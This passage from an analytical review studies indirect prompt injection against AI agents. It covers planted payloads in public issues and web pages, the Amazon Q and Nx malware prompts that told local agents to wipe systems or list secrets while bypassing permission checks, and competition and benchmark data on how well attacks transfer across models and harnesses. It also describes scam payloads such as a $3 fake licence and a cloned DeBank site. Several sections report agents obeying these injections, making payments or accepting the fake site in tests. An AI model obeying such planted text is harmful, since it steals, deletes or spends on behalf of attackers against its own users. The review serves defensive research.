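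The researchers tested all 43 attacks on five models, using simulated tools and one response per attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none, and neither did Luna once the researchers removed the hidden comments. Luna's failures still matter because a small, fast model is a natural choice for an agent that has to process every new issue.

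When the models refused, the legitimate task failed along with the attack. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. In a few cases, the models gave no answer even without the hidden text. The tests only approximated the projects' real harnesses, and a single response cannot show how a multi-step attack would have ended.

The study recorded only the payloads people had planted, so it is not known how many deployed agents obeyed them or what the agents' owners lost. Six of the attacks were designed to send data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so some of the attackers may have been looking for bug bounties. When the researchers checked again in November 2026, 34 of the 43 payloads were still in place. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the text. Others had closed the issue containing it,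 which agents can still read.

### Prompts sent by malicious code

In two well-known incidents in 2025, attackers instead added code to software that people installed. The code was written to start an AI agent on the victim's machine and give it a prompt, as if the user had typed it. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* treats both incidents as malware that contains prompts. They were not watering-hole injections, since no agent came across the text while reading, but they show what can happen when an attacker sends the same text to agents on many machines.

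The first incident affected Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the public repository of the assistant's editor extension. Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* says the code was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt when the extension started. TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* reports that the prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's system and delete cloud resources.

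Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to July 17 and its discovery to July 23. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, mentions speculation that a million developers could have been at risk, but that isn't a count of people who installed the affected version. AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running and that the code had changed no customer's systems. AWS had an interest in playing down the incident, but the extension's code is public, so outsiders could check the error.

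The prompt never reached an agent, so the case provides no evidence of whether Amazon Q would have obeyed it. The product was separately vulnerable to text it read. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that an agent working with a malicious file could run certain commands without the user's confirmation.

In the second incident, an attack on a set of software-building tools called Nx, the prompts did reach agents. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account, that the attackers broke into the project in August 2025 by putting commands in the title of a pull request, which an automated script then ran. No AI agent was involved in that step. The attackers stole the token needed to publish Nx packages and released malicious versions, which remained available for four hours, or just over five according to Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity.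 An Nx editor extension installed these versions automatically for some developers, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

The malicious code collected access tokens and other secrets and published them in new repositories on the victims' own GitHub accounts. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, the code ran it with settings meant to bypass permission checks and prompted it to list potentially sensitive files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian (2025) analysed the published data separately. The table combines their figures with the maintainers' estimate of how widely people use Nx.

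| Measure | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weekly installations of Nx | about 6 million | Strumpflohner |
| Users with secrets published in the first phase | over 1,700 | Wiz |
| Systems where the malware targeted AI tools | 366 | GitGuardian |
| Systems where a tool wrote the requested list | 95 | GitGuardian |
| Valid secrets in the files taken with the help of AI tools | under 100 | Wiz |

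The rows come from different samples, so they do not form an exact sequence. GitGuardian, for example, found an AI tool on 33% of the affected systems, while Wiz found one on about half. The number of people who ran the malware is unknown because the malware published secrets only where it could create a repository on the victim's GitHub account. Weekly installations indicate how widely a compromised package can spread, not how many people installed the malicious versions.

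The prompts often achieved nothing, even where an AI tool was present. Some tools had no credit or valid login. Wiz reports that Claude rejected the task in almost a quarter of interactions. Gemini rejected it less often, but in almost a quarter of its interactions a default restriction to the current workspace blocked the search. In many other cases, the tools searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz first reported in *s1ngularity* that the AI-powered activity had succeeded in hundreds of cases. It later found about 250 cases in which files leaked, but the more than 20,000 leaked files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets.

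Ordinary malicious code did far more damage. It stole most of the more than 2,000 secrets leaked in the first phase, including GitHub tokens that the attackers used to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. An attacker who can run code on a machine has little need for an AI tool to find passwords in predictable places.

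The attackers tried three versions of the prompt in different releases of Nx. According to Wiz, describing the task as an authorised security test led to refusals. Better prompts might therefore have produced more useful lists, but not on machines that lacked a working AI tool or had nothing valuable to find. Wiz also notes that the models' safeguards were not deterministic, so the same prompt could succeed on one machine and fail on another with the same model.

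## Whether one text works on every deployment of a model

Researchers have repeated successful attacks on the same model, tried them on other models, and moved a model from one harness to another. The results suggest that a payload that works on one deployment is much more likely than an arbitrary text to work on another, but still often fails.

### What deployments of one model share

All deployments of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how likely each next token is. They therefore share any resistance to injections that the developer trained into the model, as well as habits about which text to trust. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found one such habit in nearly all the coding agents they tested. The agents refused to install a package that an error message recommended, but most followed a project's README to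 an untrusted download source.

Deployments of the same model can differ in almost everything else, including the system prompt, the tools, the user's request and any filters. The form in which a page reaches the model also matters. In the trials in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, payloads succeeded more than three times as often in plain text as in full page code. Zhu and colleagues planted malicious code in repositories and found that the user's request can matter even more.

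Two identical deployments can also react differently to the same page, because the software that runs a model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. An agent's work takes many steps, and a different choice early on can change all the later ones.

Deployments may also run different versions of what people loosely call the same model. In *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), attacks using the same poisoned repositories succeeded in 55.7% of trials with GLM-5.2 and 28.4% with GLM-5.3. But switching variants doesn't always lower the success rate. Attacks succeeded slightly more often on DeepSeek's V4-Pro (61.4%) than on its V4-Flash (53.6%).

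### How the Gray Swan competition worked

The Gray Swan competition provides the most data on repeated attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for a $40,000 prize pool made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues designed 41 scenarios together with AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Four scenarios served as a trial round, so the published success rates cover the other 37.

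Each scenario began mid-conversation. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant could write part of a marketing email in the inbox. The goal was to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the reply, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. Participants saw the models under random names, so they didn't know which one they were attacking.

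Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The researchers suspect that attacks were harder in the coding scenarios because these used records of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training material. When Gemini operated a screen, attacks succeeded in 16.2% of attempts, well above its average.

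A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more.

The requirement to hide the attack lowered all these rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on its reply. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the conditions about a quarter of the time.

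Other features of the competition made success easier than it would be on the open web. Participants could see the conversation and the target action, and the organisers asked AI companies to switch off their filters. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on what they tried. For every model, successes increased roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were apparently not running out of ways to break even the most resistant models.

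### Repeating an attack on the same model

To test whether successful attacks would work again, the researchers selected up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once against every model that could handle the scenario, including the model it had originally worked against. Many attacks failed against their original model. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, a rate similar to that for much weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

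Some failures were to be expected because the researchers chose texts that had each succeeded once. Any such collection includes some texts that were merely lucky, and these will usually fail the next time. However, luck can't explain most of the successes against Opus 4.5, because arbitrary attempts rarely worked. A repeat rate of 50% would result if 1% of all the texts tried worked half the time and the rest never did.

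The attacks' success may be only partly due to their text, because some scenarios were easier than others. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so the 44 attacks chosen from its failures came from the other 13. Agents will also read a planted payload during tasks in which the model is harder to fool.

A smaller experiment found a higher repeat rate. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues built a system that writes injections for web-browsing agents and improves them after each failure. They reran attacks that had already succeeded in three web applications, ten times in each, and 26 of the 30 runs succeeded (86.7%). A fixed template from an earlier test suite succeeded in one of ten runs on a code-hosting site, none on a forum and five on a marketplace. Someone who plants a payload for unknown agents is in a position closer to that of the fixed template, since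 a text written for one site and task won't fit most others.

Chance seems to matter less for attacks that weren't chosen because they had worked once. Bagmar and Saraf ran eight of their attacks ten times on each of nine agents. In 56 of the 72 combinations, the agent either caught the attack in all ten runs or missed it in all ten. In the other 16, the outcome varied between runs. One run is therefore often a good guide to the next when the text, task, model and harness stay the same.

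### Attacks that also work on other models

An attacker benefits from agents sharing a model only if a text that keeps working on that model works less often on others. In the Gray Swan reruns, whether a text worked less often on other models depended on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had first worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44–81% of trials on each of the other models, roughly as often as when they were rerun on Opus 4.5. An attacker with one of those texts would gain little from knowing which model a victim used.

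Attacks that worked on weaker models transferred much less well to other models. Of the 276 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% (rounded) against Opus 4.5. The same attacks succeeded in 25–64% of trials on the more vulnerable models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded in more than 10% of trials on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1–5%.

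Attacks that had already worked on Opus 4.5 were around thirty times as likely to work on it as attacks that had worked on some other model. Opus 4.5 failed in 2.5% of the 2,679 reruns, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally worked on it did so again, which accounts for at least 22 of those failures. That leaves at most 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks taken from other models, or 1.7%.

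Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weaker models. This pattern is plausible, but the competition results may overstate how well attacks transfer. Participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on the next, so some attacks had in effect already been tested on several models. The sample also includes only attacks that had succeeded, mostly against weaker models. Its average rates, such as 53% for Qwen3 VL, are therefore a poor guide to how often a newly planted payload would work.

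The researchers searched the successful attacks for near-identical wording and found 63 versions of a single template, all from one participant. The template had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The next most widespread template had worked in eight scenarios and against five models.

The participant had adapted each of the 63 versions to its scenario, so they weren't one fixed text. The researchers searched only among successes, so they can't tell how often the template failed. The versions do show that an attacker can reuse the same approach across many tasks and models with small changes. A payload on a public page can't change in this way unless the server shows different text to different visitors.

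Participants' broader methods transferred less well between kinds of agent. The researchers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for each of tool use, coding and operating a screen. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list. This is another reason to expect that a payload that works well on a coding assistant will do worse on a shopping agent running the same model.

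### The same model in different harnesses

The Gray Swan reruns never moved an attack to a new harness or task, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the harness in *ClawSafety*. They wrote 120 cases in which an agent works through a long series of office tasks and encounters an injection in a web page, an email or a skill file (instructions for a particular kind of work). They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses and counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the harmful action.

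| Harness for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

The choice of harness changed the overall rate by 8.6 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more. In OpenClaw, the overall rate ranged from 40% to 75% across five models. The harness also affected where injections were most effective, which was in skill files for OpenClaw and in emails for Nanobot.

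The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Only 40 cases involved web pages, so the gap between 20.0% and 33.3% is about five cases. The figures for the harnesses also may not be fully comparable. Wei and colleagues state that they ran each case three times and used the majority outcome, but no whole number of successes out of 40 gives 33.3%, so they may have counted cases differently for Nanobot and NemoClaw.

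Bagmar and Saraf's results show what such averages can hide about individual attacks. They asked coding agents to set up projects whose documentation or configuration files contained traps, such as a misspelled package name or an untrusted download source. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same projects, each in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

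In one project, the README pointed to a download source on the user's own machine. Opus 4.8 caught this attack in all ten Claude Code runs but in only 9 of 30 Copilot CLI runs. When the source was an outside website, Sonnet 4.6 missed the attack in all ten Claude Code runs and caught it in all ten Copilot CLI runs. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for approval before each command, which gives the model a chance to examine the package. They think the second result comes from security advice in Copilot CLI's system prompt, which makes the model more cautious with outside websites. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers changed the whole harness at once, so they can't be sure which part was responsible.

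Their tests covered 13 versions of the attacks, which gives 26 comparisons for the two models. An agent counts here as catching an attack if it did so in most runs. By that measure, changing the harness changed the outcome in 5 of the 26 comparisons, and replacing Opus with Sonnet in the same harness also changed it in 5 of 26. In this small sample, the harness mattered as much as the choice between two models from the same company. Many of the unchanged outcomes were for traps that every agent caught or every agent missed.

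A few lines of instructions can change the result. In a separate test, three GPT models in OpenAI's Codex all missed a download source hidden in a requirements file when they had no security advice. With the most specific advice, they caught it in 93% of runs. The same advice did nothing to stop them from installing a package version with a known security flaw, because it covered names and sources but not versions.

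How well an attack works also depends on the user's field of work. Wei and colleagues found that agents were hardest to attack in legal work and easiest in running computer systems, where urgent incidents and shared technical details made the injected requests seem more normal. The models ranked similarly in all five fields, and Sonnet 4.6 was always the safest and GPT-5.1 the most vulnerable.

### What happens to a proven attack in a new harness

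Yang and colleagues come closest to testing whether attacks that worked on one deployment also work on others. They paired four harnesses with different models: DeepSeek's harness with V4-Flash, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and OpenClaw with GLM-5.2. An automated system hid malicious code in real projects and revised the disguise until the agent ran the code while doing an ordinary task. This produced 384 poisoned repositories, which they then tried on the other combinations of model and harness.

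The next table shows how often a repository that worked against a model in its original harness also worked against that model in other harnesses. Each range covers three other harnesses, except the figure for data theft with Opus 4.8, which covers two.

| Model and original harness | Data theft | File deletion | Tampering | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, DeepSeek | 85–89% | 60–67% | 45–48% | 22% |
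| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 27–53% | 32–61% | 23–36% | 21–30% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 64% | 27–53% | 36–40% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2, OpenClaw | 53–63% | 57–79% | 41–50% | 10–29% |

Each of these attacks had succeeded in its original harness, but in a new harness with the same model, most kinds succeeded about a quarter to two-thirds of the time. The new harness doesn't account for the whole drop, because the researchers chose repositories whose attacks had worked, and some would probably have failed in a second run even in the original harness. The results don't include such a run, so the effect of the new harness can't be separated from chance. Some of the figures also rest on as few as 14 repositories.

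Planted code may transfer differently from a written instruction. Yang and colleagues point out that backdoors and tampering depend on how each agent reads and edits a project, so an agent in a different harness may never reach the malicious code. Stealing or deleting files uses more general operations, which may be why those attacks transferred better.

Here, too, attacks developed against the most resistant model worked well elsewhere. Averaged over the four kinds of payload, repositories that had worked against Opus 4.8 in Claude Code also worked against it in Codex 43% of the time. In the same harness, they worked 59% of the time against GLM-5.2, 66% against V4-Flash and 74% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacks therefore worked less often against Opus 4.8 in a new harness than against three different models, even though the attackers' system had developed them against Opus 4.8.

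Yang and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness. Across the collection, changing the harness around a model moved the average success rate by at most 9.1 percentage points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 22 to 31 points. This agrees with the results for Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw and its alternatives. But two harnesses with the same average can still fail on different attacks. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Claude Code was safer against one download source and Copilot CLI against another, so an average over both attacks would hide much of the difference.

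Written instructions can transfer very well when they are in a file that agents are supposed to obey. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes attacks in a project's rule file that make coding agents ask for packages that don't exist. The researchers developed the texts on OpenHands and reused them on Pi Coding Agent, with the same Qwen model in both. For five target packages, the attacks succeeded in 91–98% of trials by one measure and 46–93% by another. They also worked in OpenHands with other models, so the shared model was probably not the only reason for the high rates.

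A harness can also affect what happens after the model adopts an injected goal. Syros and colleagues ran GPT-4o in two browsing agents, BrowserUse and Agent-E, and attacked each 15 times on a code-hosting site. BrowserUse adopted the attacker's goal in 11 runs but completed it in only 3. Agent-E adopted it in 9 runs and completed it in 7. In Agent-E, one component plans and another operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the browser component is doing something else. The experiment doesn't test whether one fixed text works on both agents, because the researchers' system wrote separate attacks for each.

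Other measures of safety vary with the harness too. *HarnessSafe* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score on the benchmark, which isn't an attack success rate, was 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex. The models tested in Claude Code scored from 22.7 to 58.7.

Some attacks depend mostly on the harness. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tests malicious updates to hooks, which are commands that a harness runs automatically at certain points in an agent's work. In Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the success rate hardly changed with the model, with a standard deviation across models of at most 2.5 percentage points. These attacks aren't ordinary prompt injections, because the harness runs the command itself, but they show that the same attack can succeed against agents with different models if they share a harness.

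### How far a shared model predicts shared failure

How often one deployment of a model fails is a fairly good guide to how often another will. In the studies that varied both the model and the harness, changing the model usually moved the attacks' average success rate two to four times as much as changing the harness. If one deployment fails against 40% of a varied set of attacks, another deployment of the same model with similar tools and tasks will probably fail at a similar rate.

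A text that works on one deployment of a model is more likely to work on another, but it is not certain to. A text that has succeeded once has perhaps an even chance or better of succeeding again if nothing changes. In a new harness, the chance can be anywhere from about 10% to more than 90%, depending on the kind of attack. Even 10% is far above the 0.5% success rate of participants' attempts against Opus 4.5, although the comparison is rough because the attacks and models differ.

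None of these experiments tests one written instruction, placed on a page, on many independently built agents that share a model and read the page during different tasks. In such a test, each agent would have to read the page several times, to separate the effects of chance from those of the harness, and a comparison group of agents would have to run on other models. The results would also have to show which agents failed on which texts. The existing experiments mostly keep the task the same or report only averages, and both choices can make deployments look more alike than an attacker who planted a payload on the open web would find them.

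## What a payload can ask of an unknown victim

An agent that books flights, one that summarises news and one that repairs software may all read the same public page. Someone who plants a payload there doesn't know what the agents' users asked for, which tools the agents have, what the files on their machines are called or whether they can spend money. The payload's request therefore has to suit many different agents, which usually limits what the attacker can gain from each.

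In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten payloads found on live websites (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). One of them tells the agent to delete a particular folder, whose name suggests that it holds backups. This command is probably too specific to work, because an agent on a machine without that folder could obey and delete nothing. The attacker could instead ask for something that most machines contain, such as access keys, but then the agent has to find the keys and work out which ones matter.

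### What each request needs

The main kinds of request differ in what the agent must be able to do, how the attacker profits and who might notice.

| Request | What the agent must be able to do | What the attacker gains | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased summary or recommendation | Read the page and write an answer | Visitors, sales or a better reputation | The user, if the answer looks odd |
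| Small payment | Spend money without approval | The sum itself | The user, on a statement |
| Disclosure of secrets | Read the secrets and send data out | Access to accounts | Often nobody, until someone uses the secret |
| Destructive command | Run commands or delete data | Usually no money | The victim, once something is missing |

Almost every agent can produce a biased summary. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text in an email changed a summariser's output every time. The attack needed no tools, but the summariser had no protection, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products. One of Sewani's ten payloads instructed AI systems to credit a consultant by name and suggest that readers contact him about paid work. A user could easily mistake that for an ordinary recommendation,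 although the same payload also instructed the AI to keep inserting the word "cows".

Promotion requires little of the victim, which may help explain why far more of the payloads in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* promoted something than sought data. Another reason is that site owners wrote most of the payloads, and few site owners try to steal data.

Stealing a secret requires permission to read it and permission to send it somewhere. Another of Sewani's payloads contained instructions for AI assistants to send "the secret API key", a code that gives a program access to an online service. Sewani classifies this as attempted theft. But the payload also contained an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden text players look for in hacking puzzles, so the page may have been part of a game.

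An attacker can also change an action that the agent was going to take anyway. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that settles disputes in an online marketplace. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. The agent needs no extra permission to pay the larger sum, since issuing refunds is its job. Across five models and 90 such cases, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs. A defence that restricted the agents' use of tools lowered this only to 15.4%, because the agents were using the expected tools with the wrong values. The attacker must know what kind of decision the agent will make, which is easier for a buyer in a dispute than for the owner of a web page.

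Whether the user notices also depends on the agent's final reply. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) examined 2,087 successful injections and found that some replies reported the injected action while others mentioned only the user's own task. A payment left out of the reply still appears in the account's records, but a leaked password may leave no trace that the user would check.

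### A $3 licence key

In July 2026, Zscaler described two live campaigns. In one, the attacker sought a small payment using a fake documentation website for requests-secure-v2, a made-up Python library. The attacker filled the page with terms that developers search for when an installation fails, so that it would rank higher in search results. An agent looking for a fix would read that the error came from a missing licence key, which cost $3.

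These instructions were in a block of data meant for search engines and in text positioned off the screen. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or transfer about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and the page then generated a fake key. People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so the site was also an ordinary fraud. The attacker had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. Their names suggested tools for restaurant bookings, visa applications and limited-edition trainers, among other things.

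The attacker hadn't chosen a victim, but the subject of each page narrowed down which agents would read it. An agent reading a Python library's documentation is probably working on code, and may well be trying to fix an error. A request to buy a licence fits that task much better than it would fit a weather search.

To see whether agents would pay, Zscaler built one that could browse the web and make payments, and told it to help developers with coding problems. It ran the agent with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four models made the payment: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four date from 2024 or 2025.

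Four out of 26 is a share of models, not an attack success rate. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so we can't tell how often any of the 26 would pay. Zscaler sells protection against such sites and calls the results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but a test without real money or real users can't show that.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet is the only evidence of what happened outside the laboratory. The payments it had received were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used it in earlier schemes. SC Media confirms that none of the payments was for the requested 0.0012 ether, so it is unlikely that many agents paid in cryptocurrency. However, the wallet would not show card payments through Stripe, or payments to the attacker's other sites if those used different accounts.

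OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report identifies no agent that paid outside Zscaler's own tests and no user who lost money.

### A copy of DeBank

The second campaign tried to bias what agents told their users. The attacker copied the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and put the copy at a similar address ending in ".auction". Data on the page falsely listed DeBank's real site as the publisher. The attacker also used hidden text to tell AI systems to treat the copy as the official site, rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login", and avoid the word "Auction".

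An agent can do damage here without a payment tool, because the harm comes from what the user does on the copied site. Zscaler doesn't describe what happened to people who used the site, but the usual purpose of such a copy is to steal login details or the contents of a wallet.

Zscaler removed the payment tool from its agent and asked the same 26 models which addresses they trusted for DeBank, under three conditions. No model accepted the fake site when the agent also received the genuine site's content. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the agent received it with other sources but without the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent received nothing else. Zscaler counts two vulnerable models out of 26, but that total combines two conditions, and only one model failed in each.

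The test had one failure in each condition, so it can't establish how much the genuine site helps. It plausibly helps a lot, since a model given both sites can compare their addresses. A harness that retrieves several search results may protect its user from this payload even if the model would accept the fake page when shown it alone. Retrieving several results wouldn't help against the $3 licence, because the library was invented and had no genuine site.

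### Three dollars or five thousand

One of Sewani's payloads told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, with a payment link and the steps to complete the transfer. Unit 42's report from the previous month also included a $5,000 PayPal payload, possibly from the same page. Sewani takes the exact sum and steps as a sign that the attacker meant agents to carry out the transfer immediately. Someone making a quick attempt with little expectation of success could equally have included those details, and Forcepoint doesn't report any agent paying.

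Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the amounts of $1 to $5 on the sites he studied may be deliberate. Such sums are unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or worry the user, and they fall within the spending limits people typically give agents. A user who lets an agent spend up to $20 without asking would not be asked to approve a $3 licence, but the agent's harness would block a $5,000 transfer even if the model attempted it. A small fee for a software licence is also an ordinary expense, so the model is less likely to refuse it.

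However, asking for $3 earns more than asking for $5,000 only if agents are over 1,667 times as likely to pay it. This is the case when a firm spending limit rules out the larger payment. If many agents had no limit, the attacker might earn more by asking for $5,000, even if nearly all of them refused.

Zscaler's test can't show whether Banker is right about the limits, because the company deliberately gave its agent no spending limit and didn't compare the $3 request with a larger one.

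### What laboratory attackers know

Attackers in published experiments usually know much more about the agent than someone who plants a web page. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this about the Gray Swan competition, where participants saw the conversation and the target action. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker one try but shows it the user's instruction and the agent's role before it writes the payload. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker doesn't see the instruction but can watch the agent's visible actions and revise the payload. Unless the attack works, the owner of a planted page usually sees only a visitor's request for the page.

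Because of this extra knowledge, published success rates overestimate how often a planted page would succeed. This is true even of the 17.0% that Zhang and colleagues measured. Their attacker doesn't know the user's exact task, but they paired every payload with a task that required the decision the attacker wanted to influence. If only one in ten of the agents that read the payload had such a task, and the others were unaffected, the success rate over all readers would be 1.7%.

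The bias may come more from knowing the agent's tools than from knowing its task. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used automated methods to write two kinds of payload for simulated agents that handled email, banking, travel and team messages. One kind was written for a single known task, while the other had to work across many tasks, including some the attacker hadn't seen. The general payloads succeeded at least as often as the tailored ones.

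Hofer and colleagues think this is partly because the agent already has the details the attacker lacks. The names of its tools and the state of its files are in the text the model receives, so the payload only has to get the model to use them. But the experiment tested only one kind of ignorance, since the attacker still knew the agent's design and tools and could choose a goal the agent could carry out.

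The better of the two automated methods succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, but in only about 5% against GPT-5. Payloads developed on the small models did not carry over to GPT-5. An attacker who can't query the victim's model, or doesn't know which model it is, may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than one who doesn't know the user's task.

Experiments can understate the danger because researchers normally fix the harmful action in advance, whereas an attacker can pick whichever request the most agents are able and willing to carry out. For example, a biased recommendation might succeed on agents that would never send an email to a stranger. This freedom probably doesn't outweigh the advantages of seeing the conversation and the tools, and the requests that succeed most widely tend to earn the attacker least.

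### Why mass attacks are generic

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that most internet users escape harm, even when they neglect basic precautions, because most attacks on most people would cost more than they earned. An attack scales if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, as with spam. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

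One of his examples is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would pay for targeted attacks on 386 people, with an hour of minimum-wage work on each.

Personal details make an attack more convincing. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic fraudulent email and 72% for a personalised one. But a success rate 4.5 times as high can't make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. Personalising the emails would have been worthwhile for the spammer only if it cost less than about $0.00002 per recipient, which rules out any human effort. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes the same point with passwords based on pets. An attacker who knows a dog's name may occasionally get into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far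 more than the accounts are worth.

A targeted attacker needs victims who are much richer than average and whose wealth is visible from outside. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* notes that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, so such an attacker will ignore almost everyone. Those people face only attacks that are the same for every victim.

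Finding profitable victims is also expensive. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) imagines an attacker who can profit from one person in 10,000 and must succeed in one attack in 20 to break even. The attacker therefore needs an outward sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. A planted page avoids this cost because the attacker spends nothing on the agents that yield nothing.

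On Herley's account, an attacker who plants a payload should request the same cheap thing from every reader, such as the $3 licence. His argument also implies that a thief who wants something different from each victim will have to choose victims one by one.

### When the victim's agent does the research

Agents weaken that prediction. Herley assumes that an attacker has to work to learn about a victim, but a hijacked agent may already have access to the victim's files and messages. An attacker could send every agent the same request for whatever valuable information it can find. Each agent would return different results, using computing that the victim pays for.

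*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about criminals who have already broken into a computer. Today, these criminals mostly use ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays, because it works on almost anyone. A language model could instead read everything on the machine and look for what that particular person would pay most to protect.

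The researchers tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard scanning tool, and made fewer errors. Without human help, a model also found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing the emails cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts the cost of a complete attack tailored to one victim's files at about 70 cents, and argues that this makes smaller victims worth attacking.

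These costs are at least 20,000 times Herley's limit for personalising spam. But a spammer would pay for every recipient, whereas these attackers pay only for machines they have already broken into. An attacker who hijacks someone else's agent doesn't pay for the model.

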